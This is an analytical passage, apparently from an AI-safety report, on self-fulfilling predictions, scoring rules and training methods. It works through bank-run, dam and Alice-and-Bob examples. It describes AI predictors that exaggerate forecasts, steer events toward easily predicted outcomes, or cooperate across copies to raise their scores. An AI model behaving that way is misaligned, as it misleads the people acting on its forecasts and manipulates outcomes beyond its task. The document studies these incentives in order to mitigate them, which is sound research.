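Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, went further and argued that belief in any reliable predictor is enough for self-fulfilling prophecies. Suppose predictor A is forecasting what an important official will do, and predicts that the official will consult predictor B, whose forecasts have always come true. A drafts a story in which B predicts X, the official reacts, and X doesn't happen. That contradicts B's perfect record, so A changes B's prediction to match the new outcome. The official would then react differently, so A revises the story again. The revisions stop at a fixed point, where the official's reaction to B's prediction makes the prediction come true. A needs no knowledge of its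 own existence for this. Maxwell acknowledged that the revisions might not always reach a fixed point, because a change that improves one part of the story can spoil another, but he thought a good search for plausible stories would tend to end at one.

### Four routes to a fixed point

Drafting and revising such a story is a form of *explicit search*. The predictor works out how people would react to a candidate forecast p, estimates the resulting probability f(p), and tries another candidate if the two differ. In the bank example, this leaves three fixed points, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and the predictor has to output one of them. In his comments on Maxwell's post, Demski notes that such a system can steer the world by selecting which prophecy to fulfil, so its designers have to decide how it selects, even if they only make the choice random. Hudson and Treutlein expect that the system would output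 either the first fixed point it found or the one with the highest expected accuracy. It chooses between futures only in the second case. Exact fixed points can be hard to compute, but Hubinger and colleagues say that searching for an approximate one raises the same problem.

A predictor can also reach a fixed point by *matching a world model that updates on the answer*. The world model is the part of the system that represents how events will unfold. Oesterheld and colleagues describe this as a game between two players. One sets the forecast p to match the world model's current probability q. The other revises q to f(p) to account for p becoming public. Both players stop adjusting only when p = q = f(p), so the game's only equilibria are fixed points.

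The mathematics shows what this process leaves out. A *proper scoring rule* is a formula for scoring forecasts under which stating one's true belief is best, provided that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. For example, a forecast of p might score −(1 − p)² if the event happens and −p² if it doesn't. If the true probability is q, the expected score is

−q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p²

If q is held constant, the expected score changes with p at the rate 2(q − p). A predictor that follows this slope raises its forecast when p is below q and lowers it when p is above q. It then replaces q with f(p) and adjusts again. Programmers call treating f(p) as a constant when calculating how to improve the score a *stop-gradient*. In the bank example, the forecast ends at 0.1 or 0.9, depending on which side of 0.6 it starts, as it did with repeated publishing.

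If the software does not treat f(p) as a constant, the rate of change has a second term:

2(f(p) − p) + (2p − 1)f′(p)

where f′(p) is the slope of the response function. The second term is the reward for influence. It is positive when a higher forecast would make the outcome more certain. At the fixed point 0.9 the first term is zero, but the second is 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.512, so a predictor that followed the full slope would raise its forecast above 0.9 even though 0.9 is correct. With the stop-gradient, it would stay at 0.9.

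A forecast that this process leaves unchanged is *performatively stable*, like the retrained models described earlier. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under a strictly proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score only for reporting one's true belief, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. The process never compares the score at 0.1 with the score at 0.9.

This can happen inside the computer before anyone sees a forecast. Maxwell's follow-up describes a hypothetical predictor that simulates itself. The simulated predictor simulates another, and so on, until the innermost one runs out of computing power and crashes. The predictor one level up forecasts what happens after the crash. The next one forecasts what happens if people read that forecast, and each further layer applies f once more. If the innermost guess is 0.65, fourteen layers give 0.881, the same as fourteen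 rounds of publishing in the earlier table.

*Repeated retraining* leads to fixed points through the outside world. The predictor publishes a forecast, the event happens or doesn't, and developers adjust the predictor to fit the result. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent, calculates how the score would have changed if the forecast had been slightly different with the same outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the average adjustment therefore includes the stop-gradient. Under suitable conditions, the predictor settles on some fixed point but isn't rewarded for choosing one over another.

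Other training methods do select forecasts partly for their effect on the outcome. In a policy-gradient method, the predictor tries forecasts at random, and training makes those that scored well more likely. Q-learning estimates the average score of each possible forecast, and the predictor gives the one with the highest estimate. Both methods compare forecasts by the scores that followed, which reflect any influence the forecasts had on the outcome. They therefore favour the *performatively optimal* forecast, which has the highest expected score when its own influence is included. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this forecast is generally not a fixed point, so the predictor may give up some accuracy to make the outcome easier to predict.

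This helps with a disagreement in the comments on Maxwell's post. Lukas Finnveden argued that if developers let a Predict-O-Matic forecast real events and scored it on what happened, training would favour versions that took their influence into account. Maxwell said this sounded more like *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns from the rewards that follow its actions, and that he had meant ordinary training on fixed data. Finnveden replied that developers might think they were doing ordinary training when they were doing something closer to reinforcement learning. On Oesterheld and colleagues' analysis, whether training on live outcomes rewards a predictor for its influence depends on how the training adjusts the predictor. A method that tries forecasts and keeps whatever scores well does reward influence, as Finnveden suspected.

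Even without such a reward, retraining can push outcomes in a particular direction. Vanessa Kosoy gives an example with two outcomes, A and B. If the predictor says A, then A happens 99 percent of the time and B happens otherwise, but if it says B, then B always happens. The predictor assumes that its forecasts have no influence, estimates how often each outcome occurs, and names A or B at random with those probabilities. If it names B half the time, B happens 50.5 percent of the time, so its estimate for B rises and it names B more often. This continues until it almost always says B. Retraining therefore favours the outcome that the forecasts bring about more reliably, even though the predictor never compares the two futures.

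*Repeated questioning* can have a similar effect without any retraining. In the follow-up, Maxwell imagines operators who repeatedly ask the same question, while the predictor receives current news that includes its last answer. Each new answer takes into account how people are responding to the previous one, and the operators keep asking until the answer stops changing. Two predictors with no knowledge of themselves could settle on an answer in the same way by reading each other's forecasts.

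Demski describes a person who often asks a predictor what they are going to do and tends to follow the answer if they can. Their behaviour becomes more regular and so easier to predict, and the predictor settles on the forecasts that work best as suggestions. Demski says the two together are in effect optimizing for a fixed point, though neither is looking for one. A sufficiently good predictor might foresee the whole process and start with the final answer.

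Repeated forecasts may also fail to settle on one value. In the earlier example of the central bank's rescue, no forecast is correct, so an operator who kept asking would alternately get 0.8 and 0.1.

### Why attention to the present question is not enough

A predictor is *myopic* if it chooses each forecast only for the accuracy of that forecast. Hudson and Treutlein contrast this with a predictor that maximizes its total accuracy over its lifetime. Such a predictor would benefit from steering people towards asking it a rapid stream of easy questions, and might even give a poor forecast today if that led to more easy questions later. Myopia removes this incentive to influence future questions.

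Myopia does not remove the incentive to influence the outcome of the present question. Hubinger and colleagues explain that a myopic predictor still benefits from a fixed point that makes the outcome easy to predict, because that gives the best score on the question at hand. The newspaper's forecast, for example, affects whether the bank it is about suffers a run. A predictor that takes account of this influence and optimizes only its score for this bank would still have a reason to prefer 0.1 or 0.9 to 0.6, since each leaves less doubt about whether there will be a run.

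Hudson and Treutlein think that many training procedures may plausibly produce myopic predictors by default, but say that developers can't currently guarantee this or test for it. They also describe how a myopic predictor could cooperate across questions. Suppose it treats its own choice as evidence of what its past and future copies choose. Each copy optimizes only its score on its own question, but it scores better if the others use their forecasts to make that question easier. A copy might then accept a slightly lower score to make the others' questions easier, expecting them to do the same. This cooperation relies on a contested kind of reasoning in decision theory, but the influence within a single question does not depend on that reasoning.

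### Experiments on hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learning systems exploit their influence on their own data. They call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve performance, and *hidden* if the system would not learn that behaviour even with unlimited training. For example, a news recommender that designers judge by how well it predicts clicks could score better by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. If its learning method never registers that effect, the incentive is present but hidden.

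In their simplest test, the system repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best forecast for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round, which makes it easy to predict. Predicting just over 0.5 instead of zero adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error, but it lowers the total over the two rounds if it removes more than 0.25 from the error on the other number in the next round. The designers want the system to predict zero for both, and it fails the test to the extent that it gives up accuracy now to make a later round easier.

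Ordinary gradient descent passed because each adjustment used only the error in the current round, where a forecast above 0.5 is just a mistake. But systems could fail badly when the researchers added *population-based training*, even though the formula for measuring error stayed the same. This method trains several learners in parallel. After a fixed number of rounds, it replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of learners from the best 20 percent and makes small random changes to settings such as the speed of learning. A learner that had made its own later rounds easier scored better in this comparison, so training copied it.

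A second test aimed to produce myopic systems, which act only to maximize their immediate reward. Each system played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. In this game, cooperating lowers a player's own reward and raises the other player's. A myopic system should never cooperate, because only its future self would benefit. Some systems learned to cooperate anyway, including some that used Q-learning, although the researchers had set them to maximize only the immediate reward. This setting therefore does not guarantee that the learning method will produce a myopic system.

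In a simulated news service, recommenders with population-based training changed users' interests earlier, faster and more than recommenders without it. Krueger and colleagues built the possibility of influence into the simulation, so the results don't measure how large the effect would be in a real service. They do show that a developer can reward influence without changing the stated goal. A company that ran several versions of a forecaster for different groups of customers, and kept the version with the best record, would also favour influence if each version's forecasts affected the events on which the company scored it.

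### Language models that make forecasts

Training an AI forecaster on questions that are already settled is very different from training it on open ones. A forecast made in training can't affect an election that took place last year, so even a policy-gradient method has no influence to reward. How the forecaster behaves once its forecasts are published then depends on how it generalizes. If developers instead publish its forecasts on open questions and train it on the results, the training method matters. Gradient descent on the outcomes leads towards some fixed point, while reinforcement learning can reward the forecaster for making events more predictable.

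The distinction between the two kinds of training can become less clear over time. In the loop that Fybish and Susnjak describe, a model's predictions influence the world, and its next version trains on data from that changed world. A question may be settled before the new version trains on it, yet the old version's forecast may have influenced the outcome. The new version can't change that outcome, but it may learn what happens when a predictor much like itself publishes a forecast.

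Tests on past questions can measure a forecaster's skill without measuring whether it takes account of its own influence. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) took yes-or-no questions and human forecasts from the public forecasting site Metaculus, showed language models the headlines of related news, and compared how the models and the human forecasters revised their estimates. The paper warns that such forecasts may influence decisions in politics, economics or health, but its comparison did not cover how the models' forecasts affect the world.

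Krueger and colleagues observed learners exploiting their influence in small simulations, but neither of the two language-model studies tested for anything similar. Experimenters could test for it directly by asking a model the same question twice, telling it once that thousands of depositors will act on its answer and once that nobody will see it. They would also describe how the depositors respond to each possible forecast. A consequence-blind model should give the same answer both times. If the answers differed, the model would be taking its influence into account. If the response curve had several fixed points, the test would also show whether the model consistently chose one of them.

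## What rewards for accuracy favour when predictions have influence

If a predictor takes its influence into account and training has taught it to pick the forecast with the highest expected score, its choice depends on the scoring rule and on how people respond. Scoring rules that reward honesty when forecasts have no influence can reward exaggeration when they do. They can also reward forecasts that make events easier to predict.

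### Two ways to lose points

The *logarithmic scoring rule* gives a forecast p a score of ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, where ln is the natural logarithm. Scores are never above zero, and higher is better. If the newspaper prints a 0.9 probability of a bank run, it scores −0.105 if there is a run and −2.303 if there isn't. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that developers already use this rule, with the sign reversed, to train large language models to predict text.

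If the true probability of a run is q, the expected score is

q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

Suppose q is 0.3 whatever the newspaper prints. A forecast of 0.3 has an expected score of −0.611, while 0.2 gets −0.639 and 0.4 gets −0.632. The honest forecast does best, as it does for every other value of q, so the rule is strictly proper. But this depends on q not changing with p. Most research on scoring rules makes that assumption, and according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), McCarthy stated it explicitly in 1956.

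The expected loss is the sum of two penalties. The *uncertainty* penalty is the loss that remains even when the forecaster reports the true probability, because the outcome is uncertain. It is 0.693 for an event with a 50 percent chance and falls to zero as the chance approaches 0 or 100 percent. The *mismatch* penalty is the extra loss from reporting a number other than the true probability. A forecaster without influence can reduce only the mismatch penalty. When the prediction p influences the outcome, so that the true probability is f(p), the forecaster can also reduce the uncertainty penalty by reporting a number that makes people's behaviour more predictable.

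### The highest-scoring forecast of the bank run

The two penalties are easy to calculate for the newspaper's response curve, whose fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9:

| Forecast | True probability of a run | Uncertainty penalty | Mismatch penalty | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.055 | 0.086 | 0.293 | 0.008 | −0.301 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.325 | 0 | −0.325 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.673 | 0 | −0.673 |
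| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0 | −0.325 |
| 0.973 | 0.937 | 0.234 | 0.018 | −0.252 |
| 0.999 | 0.946 | 0.211 | 0.165 | −0.376 |

The forecasts 0.1 and 0.9 have the same score because the score depends only on how easy the outcome is to predict, and a bank that will probably survive is as easy to predict as one that will probably collapse. The forecast of 0.6 is just as correct but scores much worse because it leaves more doubt about the outcome.

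The highest-scoring forecast is about 0.973, which is not one of the three. It makes the true probability about 0.937. By printing 0.973 instead of 0.9, the newspaper frightens more depositors into withdrawing, which lowers the uncertainty penalty by 0.091. The exaggeration lowers the score by only 0.018. A forecast of 0.999 would lose more through exaggeration than it gained through lower uncertainty, because the log score falls steeply when a near-certain forecast turns out wrong.

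The predictor has a similar incentive to distort its forecast at low probabilities. A forecast of about 0.055 reassures depositors enough to lower the true probability to 0.086, and it scores better than the correct forecast of 0.1. A forecast of 0.973 scores better still, but only because depositors respond more strongly near 0.9, where the slope of the curve is 0.64, than near 0.1, where it is 0.4. If they responded more strongly to reassurance than to alarm, the same predictor under the same scoring rule could score best with a forecast that protects the bank.

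An audit could in principle reveal the exaggeration, since runs would follow 93.7 percent of the time instead of the predicted 97.3 percent. But the auditor would need about 180 similar banks, all with the same forecast, for that gap to be twice its standard error. Even then, the auditor would see only that the forecaster was slightly overconfident.

The quadratic score from the earlier discussion of training gives a more extreme result. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 tie again, at −0.09, but the best forecast is exactly 1, which scores −0.054. The newspaper would announce that a run was certain when its true probability was 0.946. Oesterheld and colleagues found that the best forecasts under this rule are often at or close to 0 or 1, even when the true probability is not. The log score prevents complete certainty because a forecast of 1 that turns out wrong scores minus infinity.

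### Why the best forecast is almost never correct

The bank is not a special case. Let G(p) be the expected score of a forecast p when p is correct, let g(p) be the slope of G, and let g′(p) be the slope of g. For any strictly proper rule, G curves upwards like a bowl, so correct forecasts near at least one end of the scale score better than those in the middle. When f and G are smooth and the best forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1, a small change in either direction can't improve the score, which means that

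g′(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)g(p) = 0

The second term is again the reward for influence. At a fixed point the first term is zero, so that forecast can be the best one only if the second term is also zero. This happens only if the response curve is flat at that point, so that a small change in the forecast has no influence, or if the point is at the bottom of the bowl.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if f is drawn at random from a wide range of smooth functions, the probability is zero that the best forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1 and is also a fixed point. The result doesn't cover forecasts of exactly 0 or 1, and it doesn't mean the error has to be large.

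The wheat growers happen to be an exception. Their response function, f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p, has its fixed point at 0.5, where the expected score of an honest forecast is at its minimum under both the log and the quadratic score. The curve is flat there, so honesty is optimal. But if the chance of an oversupply without any warning were 0.9 instead of 0.8, the fixed point would be 0.5625, and the quadratic score would favour a forecast of about 0.545, which would make the true probability 0.573. The predictor would soften its warning slightly because a stronger one would make more growers change their plans and bring the probability of an oversupply closer to 0.5.

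Oesterheld and colleagues say that consulting a predictor only when there is a single correct forecast, and it describes a safe outcome, could avoid these problems if the predictor reports fixed points. They prove that this approach can fail if the predictor maximizes its score. For any strictly proper scoring rule and any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, there is a response function that has no other fixed point and still gives some incorrect forecast a higher score than the correct one.

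The proof starts from an imaginary world in which every forecast makes itself true, so all forecasts are correct and an extreme forecast scores best. If people respond slightly less strongly, only one forecast is still correct. The extreme forecast becomes slightly inaccurate, but it still scores better than the correct one if the change is small enough.

Rewarding accuracy can favour a forecast that makes a harmful outcome much more likely. Suppose the true probability of a run is 0.2 for any forecast up to 0.2, and rises by 0.97 percentage points for each additional point in the forecast. The only correct forecast is 0.2, with an expected log score of −0.500. A forecast of 0.995 makes the true probability 0.971 and scores −0.158. If the newspaper kept replacing its forecast with the true probability that forecast produced, it would gradually return to 0.2, but a predictor that maximized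 its score would stay at 0.995. Oesterheld and colleagues use a family of such curves to show that the best-scoring forecast can be nearly accurate and still differ from the only correct one by almost the full range from 0 to 1.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already shown in a more specific model that strictly proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world. Chan also added audits to the model and found a simple class of scoring rules that discourages such manipulation. Oesterheld and colleagues allow a much wider range of response functions than Chan does.

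### How large the errors can be

Rearranging the equation for the best forecast gives the size of its error:

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p) / g′(p)

The error equals the predictor's influence, f′(p), times a ratio that depends only on the scoring rule. At the best forecast of the bank run, the slope of the response curve, f′(p), is about 0.376 and the ratio for the log score is about 0.095, so the error is 0.036, as in the table.

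Oesterheld and colleagues turn this into a general limit. If L is the largest absolute slope of f, the error of the best forecast is at most L times the largest absolute value of the ratio. For one probability, this value is 0.5 under the quadratic score and about 0.22 under the log score. A predictor with little influence therefore can't gain by straying far from the truth, and using the log score roughly halves the limit on the error. If L is below 1, dividing the limit on the error by 1 − L gives a limit on the forecast's distance from the single fixed point. This limit becomes useless as L approaches 1, as the example with the slope of 0.97 shows.

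They also ran simulations to see whether typical errors come close to these limits, using straight-line response functions with slopes from 0 to 1 for two outcomes. Suppose the fixed point is 0.7 and the slope is 0.25, so that raising the forecast by four points raises the true probability by one. The best forecast under the quadratic score is then 0.8, while the true probability is 0.725. With the same slope and a fixed point of 0.833, the best forecast is 1 and the error reaches the limit of 12.5 percentage points. In the simulations, the largest errors matched the limit for slopes up to 0.5. At higher slopes the errors shrank, because people's responses made almost any forecast come nearly true.

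For five outcomes, they generated 1,000 random linear response functions, 948 of which gave a result within the time limit. They measured the error as the square root of the summed squared differences between the five forecast probabilities and the five true ones. The average error was 0.100, about the same as overstating one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understating another's by seven. The median was 0.076. The error correlated somewhat more strongly with how far the fixed point was from giving all five outcomes equal probability (0.41) than with how strongly forecasts influenced outcomes (0.31).

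Errors above 5 to 10 percent were common in these simulations. The simulated worlds were arbitrary, though, and many gave the predictor far more influence than a single forecast usually has. Although the simulations show how much a predictor with that much influence could gain from misreporting, they can't be used to estimate how large real forecasters' errors would be.

### Two outcomes and more than two

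Part of the error depends on the scoring rule, and for two outcomes a designer can choose a rule that makes this part very small. Oesterheld and colleagues use one in which G(p) is proportional to e^(Kp), where the designer picks K. The ratio g(p)/g′(p) is then 1/K everywhere, so the error is at most L/K. The steepest slope of the bank's response curve, L, is about 1.245, so K = 125 would keep the error below one percentage point.

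The drawback is that the stakes become very uneven. With K = 125, a small misreport of a given size lowers the predictor's expected score about a billion times more when the true probability is two-thirds than when it is one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near one probability and a few cents near another. They expect that an AI model trained this way might be much worse at forecasting in the range where little is at stake. They also prove that every proper scoring rule with such a tight guarantee has stakes that vary enormously across the range of probabilities.

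The rule also doesn't steer the predictor toward the better fixed point, and in the bank example it rewards the predictor for causing a run. Because e^(Kp) grows with p, a correct forecast of 0.9 scores far better than a correct forecast of 0.1, whereas the log score gives both the same expected score. The designer could reverse this incentive by applying the formula to the probability that the bank survives, but would then have to know, for every question, which answer is better for people.

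With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response function with a given L. A forecast of three outcomes is a point in a triangle, and correct forecasts with equal scores form contour lines, like lines of equal height on a map. If a contour is nearly straight, moving the forecast along it lowers the predictor's score only slightly. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a response function in which such a move shifts the true probabilities towards values where correct forecasts score higher, so the predictor gains by moving away from the truth. This construction doesn't work with two outcomes, because the forecast is then a single probability, which can only go up or down.

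This impossibility result rules out a perfect scoring rule, but a rule with errors small enough for practical use could still exist. When L is small, the proof shows only that an error of about 1.3 percent of L is unavoidable.

Another option is to reward the predictor for low *regret* instead of a high raw score. Regret is the gap between the predictor's score and what the best possible forecaster would have earned on the same events, which are still caused by the predictor's own forecasts. The average gap is the mismatch penalty in the bank table. It is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and 0.018 at 0.973, so a predictor that minimized regret would have no reason to exaggerate and no preference between a safe bank and a run. Under some technical conditions, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that average regret shrinks to zero over many rounds if and only if average forecasting error does. They also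 find that a prediction market ends up close to a fixed point if each trader has little weight. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead has predictors compete in a zero-sum contest.

### Alice, Bob and the easier future

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when there are several fixed points, every strictly proper scoring rule gives its best score to the lowest or the highest, never to one in between, such as 0.6 in the bank example. If the rule treats both outcomes alike, as the log score does, it favours the fixed point closest to 0 or 1.

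The essay *Predictors as Agents* illustrates how this might affect people. Alice and Bob work in an AI laboratory, and each suspects the other of plotting against them. Bob asks the laboratory's AI system what Alice will do. If it predicts that she will publicly denounce him, he takes this as confirmation and spreads rumours about her, which leads her to denounce him. If it predicts that she will support him on an important issue, he decides he was wrong and tries to make peace, which leads her to support him. Either prediction would come true, and the essay argues that the system would pick whichever future was simpler to predict.

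Suppose that Alice denounces Bob 95 percent of the time after the first prediction and supports him 80 percent of the time after the second. Correct forecasts of these two futures have expected log scores of −0.199 and −0.500, so a predictor that maximized its score would start the feud, even if it had no preference about whether Alice and Bob should be friends. If the percentages were swapped, it would reconcile them.

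The essay's author later retracted the argument in an added note. In the note's example, a system gives one self-fulfilling future, A, a probability of 70 percent and another, B, 30 percent. Because its predictions come true, A happens about 70 percent of the time. Training on those results improves the system's predictions of each future's details, but does not push it to shift probability from A to B, even if B is much easier to predict. The author now expects the system to settle on a mixture of futures that reflects what is simple for it to learn.

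The retraction is right about a system whose training only adjusts its predictions to match what it observes, the stop-gradient case discussed earlier. The Alice and Bob story still describes a predictor that compares the scores of different forecasts and chooses the one that scores highest.

### Whether predictable futures are bad ones

A common fear is that a powerful predictor would push the world towards disaster because disasters are predictable. This fear has some basis in the extreme case. A predictor that had to forecast everything people do would have an easy task in a world without people, because there would be no elections, inventions or changes of mind to forecast. *Predictors as Agents* imagines a speech so effective that everyone who hears it repeats it and then behaves in a very predictable way, perhaps by killing themselves, but says it isn't clear that such a speech exists.

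But many good things are predictable too. Trains that run on time are easier to forecast than trains that don't, and a country with orderly elections is easier to forecast than one in a civil war. Deposit insurance makes bank runs both rarer and more predictable, because depositors who know their savings are safe have less reason to react to a newspaper report. The bank example doesn't support the idea that accuracy favours harm as such, since correct forecasts of survival and collapse score equally well.

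Which future is easier to predict also depends on the question. Suppose a run always empties the bank, while a bank that survives ends the month with one of ten equally likely levels of deposits. Suppose also that a run, if it comes, is equally likely to start on any of the next 30 days. The newspaper can still bring about either a 10 percent or a 90 percent chance of a run, and it forecasts the details correctly. Its expected log scores would be:

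| Question | With a 10% chance of a run | With a 90% chance of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Will there be a run? | −0.325 | −0.325 |
| How much will the bank hold in deposits at the end of the month? | −2.397 | −0.555 |
| On which day will a run start, if there is one? | −0.665 | −3.386 |

The question about deposits favours collapse, because an empty bank leaves nothing more to predict. The question about dates favours survival instead, since a run adds 30 possible answers. Neither question is about whether a run would be good or bad, and someone who wrote either one might not notice that it favours one outcome.

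The time horizon matters for similar reasons. A bank's collapse immediately settles the question of its deposits, but it can make employment, prices and politics harder to predict for years. A predictor scored only on the deposits is not penalised for that wider disorder, while one that has to forecast the whole economy would score worse because of it. But broad questions can also be dangerous, because they reward a predictor for removing any source of variety in human life that it can influence.

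How predictable a future is also depends on the predictor. *Predictors as Agents* notes that a future can be hard to forecast because it is truly random, or because the predictor hasn't worked out, or can't feasibly compute, what will happen. A more capable system might therefore find a complicated, thriving society nearly as easy to predict as a simple one, and would gain less by simplifying it. It might also be better at finding forecasts that change what people do.

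Rewarding accuracy favours predictable futures, whether they are good or bad, so the score gives the predictor no reason to avoid a bad future that is easier to predict. But its forecasts can bring about such a future only if the people who read them don't prevent it. A newspaper that announces a 97 percent chance of a bank run, for example, also alerts the central bank, which may then prevent the run.

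## Why confident predictions of recognised disasters defeat themselves

Hubinger and colleagues give a reason for hope about predictors that search for forecasts that will stay correct after people read them. People wouldn't carry out a plan that the predictor expected to end in catastrophe, so a forecast of catastrophe would usually turn out wrong, and the forecasts that stayed correct would lean towards good outcomes. Hubinger and colleagues reply that these forecasts only have to *look* good to their readers. Both the hope and the reply assume that readers will act to prevent an obvious disaster once it is forecast, which makes the forecast false.

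### The premises

The argument needs four premises about a bad outcome and the people who read a forecast of it:

1. The people who could prevent the outcome see the forecast and believe it.
2. They recognise from the forecast that the outcome is bad.
3. They can make the outcome unlikely in the time they have.
4. They do so whenever the forecast is at or above some level t.

Suppose people act to prevent a disaster when its forecast probability is at least t, and that their action lowers the risk to r, which is below t. Any forecast of t or more is then too high, because it leads people to act and the true probability becomes r. No such forecast is a fixed point, so only forecasts below t can be correct, and those are too low to make anyone act.

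So if a confident forecast of some outcome stays correct, at least one premise is false for that outcome. Perhaps nobody could prevent it, or readers saw nothing in the forecast that they wanted to prevent. A future *looks acceptable* if readers, judging by what they read in the prediction, don't act to prevent it. When readers are attentive and powerful, a predictor can confidently and correctly announce only futures that look acceptable. These futures aren't necessarily good, because readers may leave one alone out of indifference, or because preventing it would take too much effort or money.

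This works even if the predictor doesn't care what happens to anyone. If it searches for fixed points, it rejects a confident forecast of a recognised disaster because the forecast would be wrong once published, which is also why it rejects 0.3 in the bank example.

Forecasts of smaller risks can still be correct. Suppose t is 0.2 and a disaster has a 15 percent chance of happening if nobody acts. A forecast of 0.15 is below t, so nobody acts and the forecast is correct. With ten independent disasters of this kind, the chance that at least one happens is about 80 percent, although no single forecast is high enough to make anyone act.

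### A failing dam

Suppose a dam has a 0.8 probability of failing this winter if nobody acts (the dam's numbers are all invented). The town below will fully repair it if the published forecast is 0.2 or more, and the repairs would cut the risk to 0.05. As with the central bank's rescue earlier, no forecast is correct. A forecast of 0.8 leads to repairs and a true probability of 0.05, while a forecast of 0.05 leads to no repairs and leaves the risk at 0.8.

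Philip Boeken and colleagues give a starker version in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. Policy makers introduce social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above 50 percent, and otherwise do nothing. In this simplified example, distancing always keeps cases low and doing nothing always leads to many. A forecast of 90 percent is therefore followed by few cases, and a forecast of 10 percent by many. Boeken and colleagues note that people sometimes call this the *prophet's dilemma*, in which no forecast can be right.

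The dilemma depends on a sudden jump in the response. Suppose instead that the town does more repair work the higher the forecast is, so that

f(p) = 0.8/(1 + 20p)

| Published forecast | True probability that the dam fails |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 0.40 | 0.09 |
| 0.80 | 0.05 |

Setting f(p) equal to p gives 20p² + p − 0.8 = 0, and the only solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.177. At this value, the forecast prompts the town to make enough repairs to lower the risk to the forecast itself. Someone who sees only this number can't tell that the risk would have been 0.8 without the repairs.

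A commenter on the essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* argues that most real cases are like this one, where the response to a forecast is smooth enough for a correct forecast to exist. The commenter's exception is a friend who tries to spoil your prediction of their half-marathon time.

A correct forecast can also become possible when the predictor is unsure how readers will respond. Suppose the town still makes an all-or-nothing decision, but the predictor doesn't know its threshold and considers every value from 0.1 to 0.3 equally likely. At a forecast of 0.247, the chance that the town acts is about 74 percent. The overall risk is then 0.26 × 0.8 + 0.74 × 0.05, which is about 0.247, so the forecast is correct. The prophet's dilemma is therefore most serious when the forecaster knows exactly what level of risk will trigger a strong response, for example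 because a government has published a rule.

### When readers don't recognise the disaster

Suppose the predictor forecasts only that the water pressure at a certain sensor will pass a certain value, and nobody in the town knows that the dam fails when this happens. Nobody responds, so the response function is flat at 0.8, and a forecast of 0.8 is correct. The physical event is the same as before, but the new description has changed how people respond and therefore which forecast is correct.

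There are also cases in between. If only a share s of the town understands the forecast, and the response is weaker in proportion, the response function becomes 0.8/(1 + 20sp):

| Share of readers who recognise the disaster | Correct forecast |
|---|---|
| All | 0.18 |
| Half | 0.24 |
| A quarter | 0.31 |
| A tenth | 0.43 |
| None | 0.80 |

As fewer people recognise the danger, the correct forecast rises slowly at first, because a higher forecast makes those who still recognise it work harder to prevent the disaster. The forecast gets close to 0.8 only when almost nobody sees the danger. A very likely disaster can therefore stay very likely after the forecast is published if people don't recognise it as a disaster, so a prediction that comes true may describe a bad outcome that looks good.

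Research on hurricanes suggests that recognising a danger affects whether people act on it. *Determinants of Hurricane Evacuation from a Large Representative Sample* studied people on the US Gulf Coast. The odds of evacuating were about five times as high among people who saw a greater risk from storm surge, the seawater that a storm pushes inland, but only about 1.6 times as high among those who saw a greater risk from wind. These associations don't prove that recognising the risk made people leave, but they suggest that a forecaster who mentions the storm without making the flooding clear might get a much weaker response.

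### Useful warnings that turn out false

*Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore, 2026) retells the biblical story of Jonah, who prophesies the destruction of the wicked city of Nineveh. The inhabitants believe him and repent, so the city survives and the prophecy turns out to be false. A predictor that published only forecasts that would stay correct after publication could not have made this prophecy.

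Holtman (2021) writes in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* that when people ask an AI system to identify future risks, they want predictions that "turn into self-negating prophecies".

If the predictor could publish only correct forecasts, it would have to stay silent in the all-or-nothing town, where no forecast is correct. Without a warning, the dam has an 80 percent chance of failing. People who understood the rule might learn to treat silence as a warning, but they would have to tell this silence apart from silence for some other reason.

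With the gradual response, the correct forecast does less harm. A forecast of 0.177 still leads the town to do enough work to cut the risk from 0.8 to 0.177. A forecast of 0.8 would cut it further, to about 0.05, so among 100 such dams the correct forecast would lead to about 13 more failures than the exaggerated one. This assumes that people keep believing a forecaster whose warnings are far too high. If they learned to discount the warnings, the response function would change and some of the benefit of exaggerating would disappear.

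In these two examples, a predictor that maximised its expected log score would do better for the town than one that published only fixed points. For the all-or-nothing town, a forecast of 0.8 scores −1.54 and a forecast of 0.05 scores −2.41. The best forecast is 0.2, which scores −0.29. It is the lowest forecast that still prompts repairs, and it exaggerates the remaining risk fourfold. With the gradual response, the best forecast is about 0.24, which lowers the true risk to about 0.14. The predictor gains by prompting repairs because a dam that will almost certainly hold is easy to predict. The town loses this benefit if people don't recognise the danger, because the best forecast is then 0.8 and the risk stays at 0.8.

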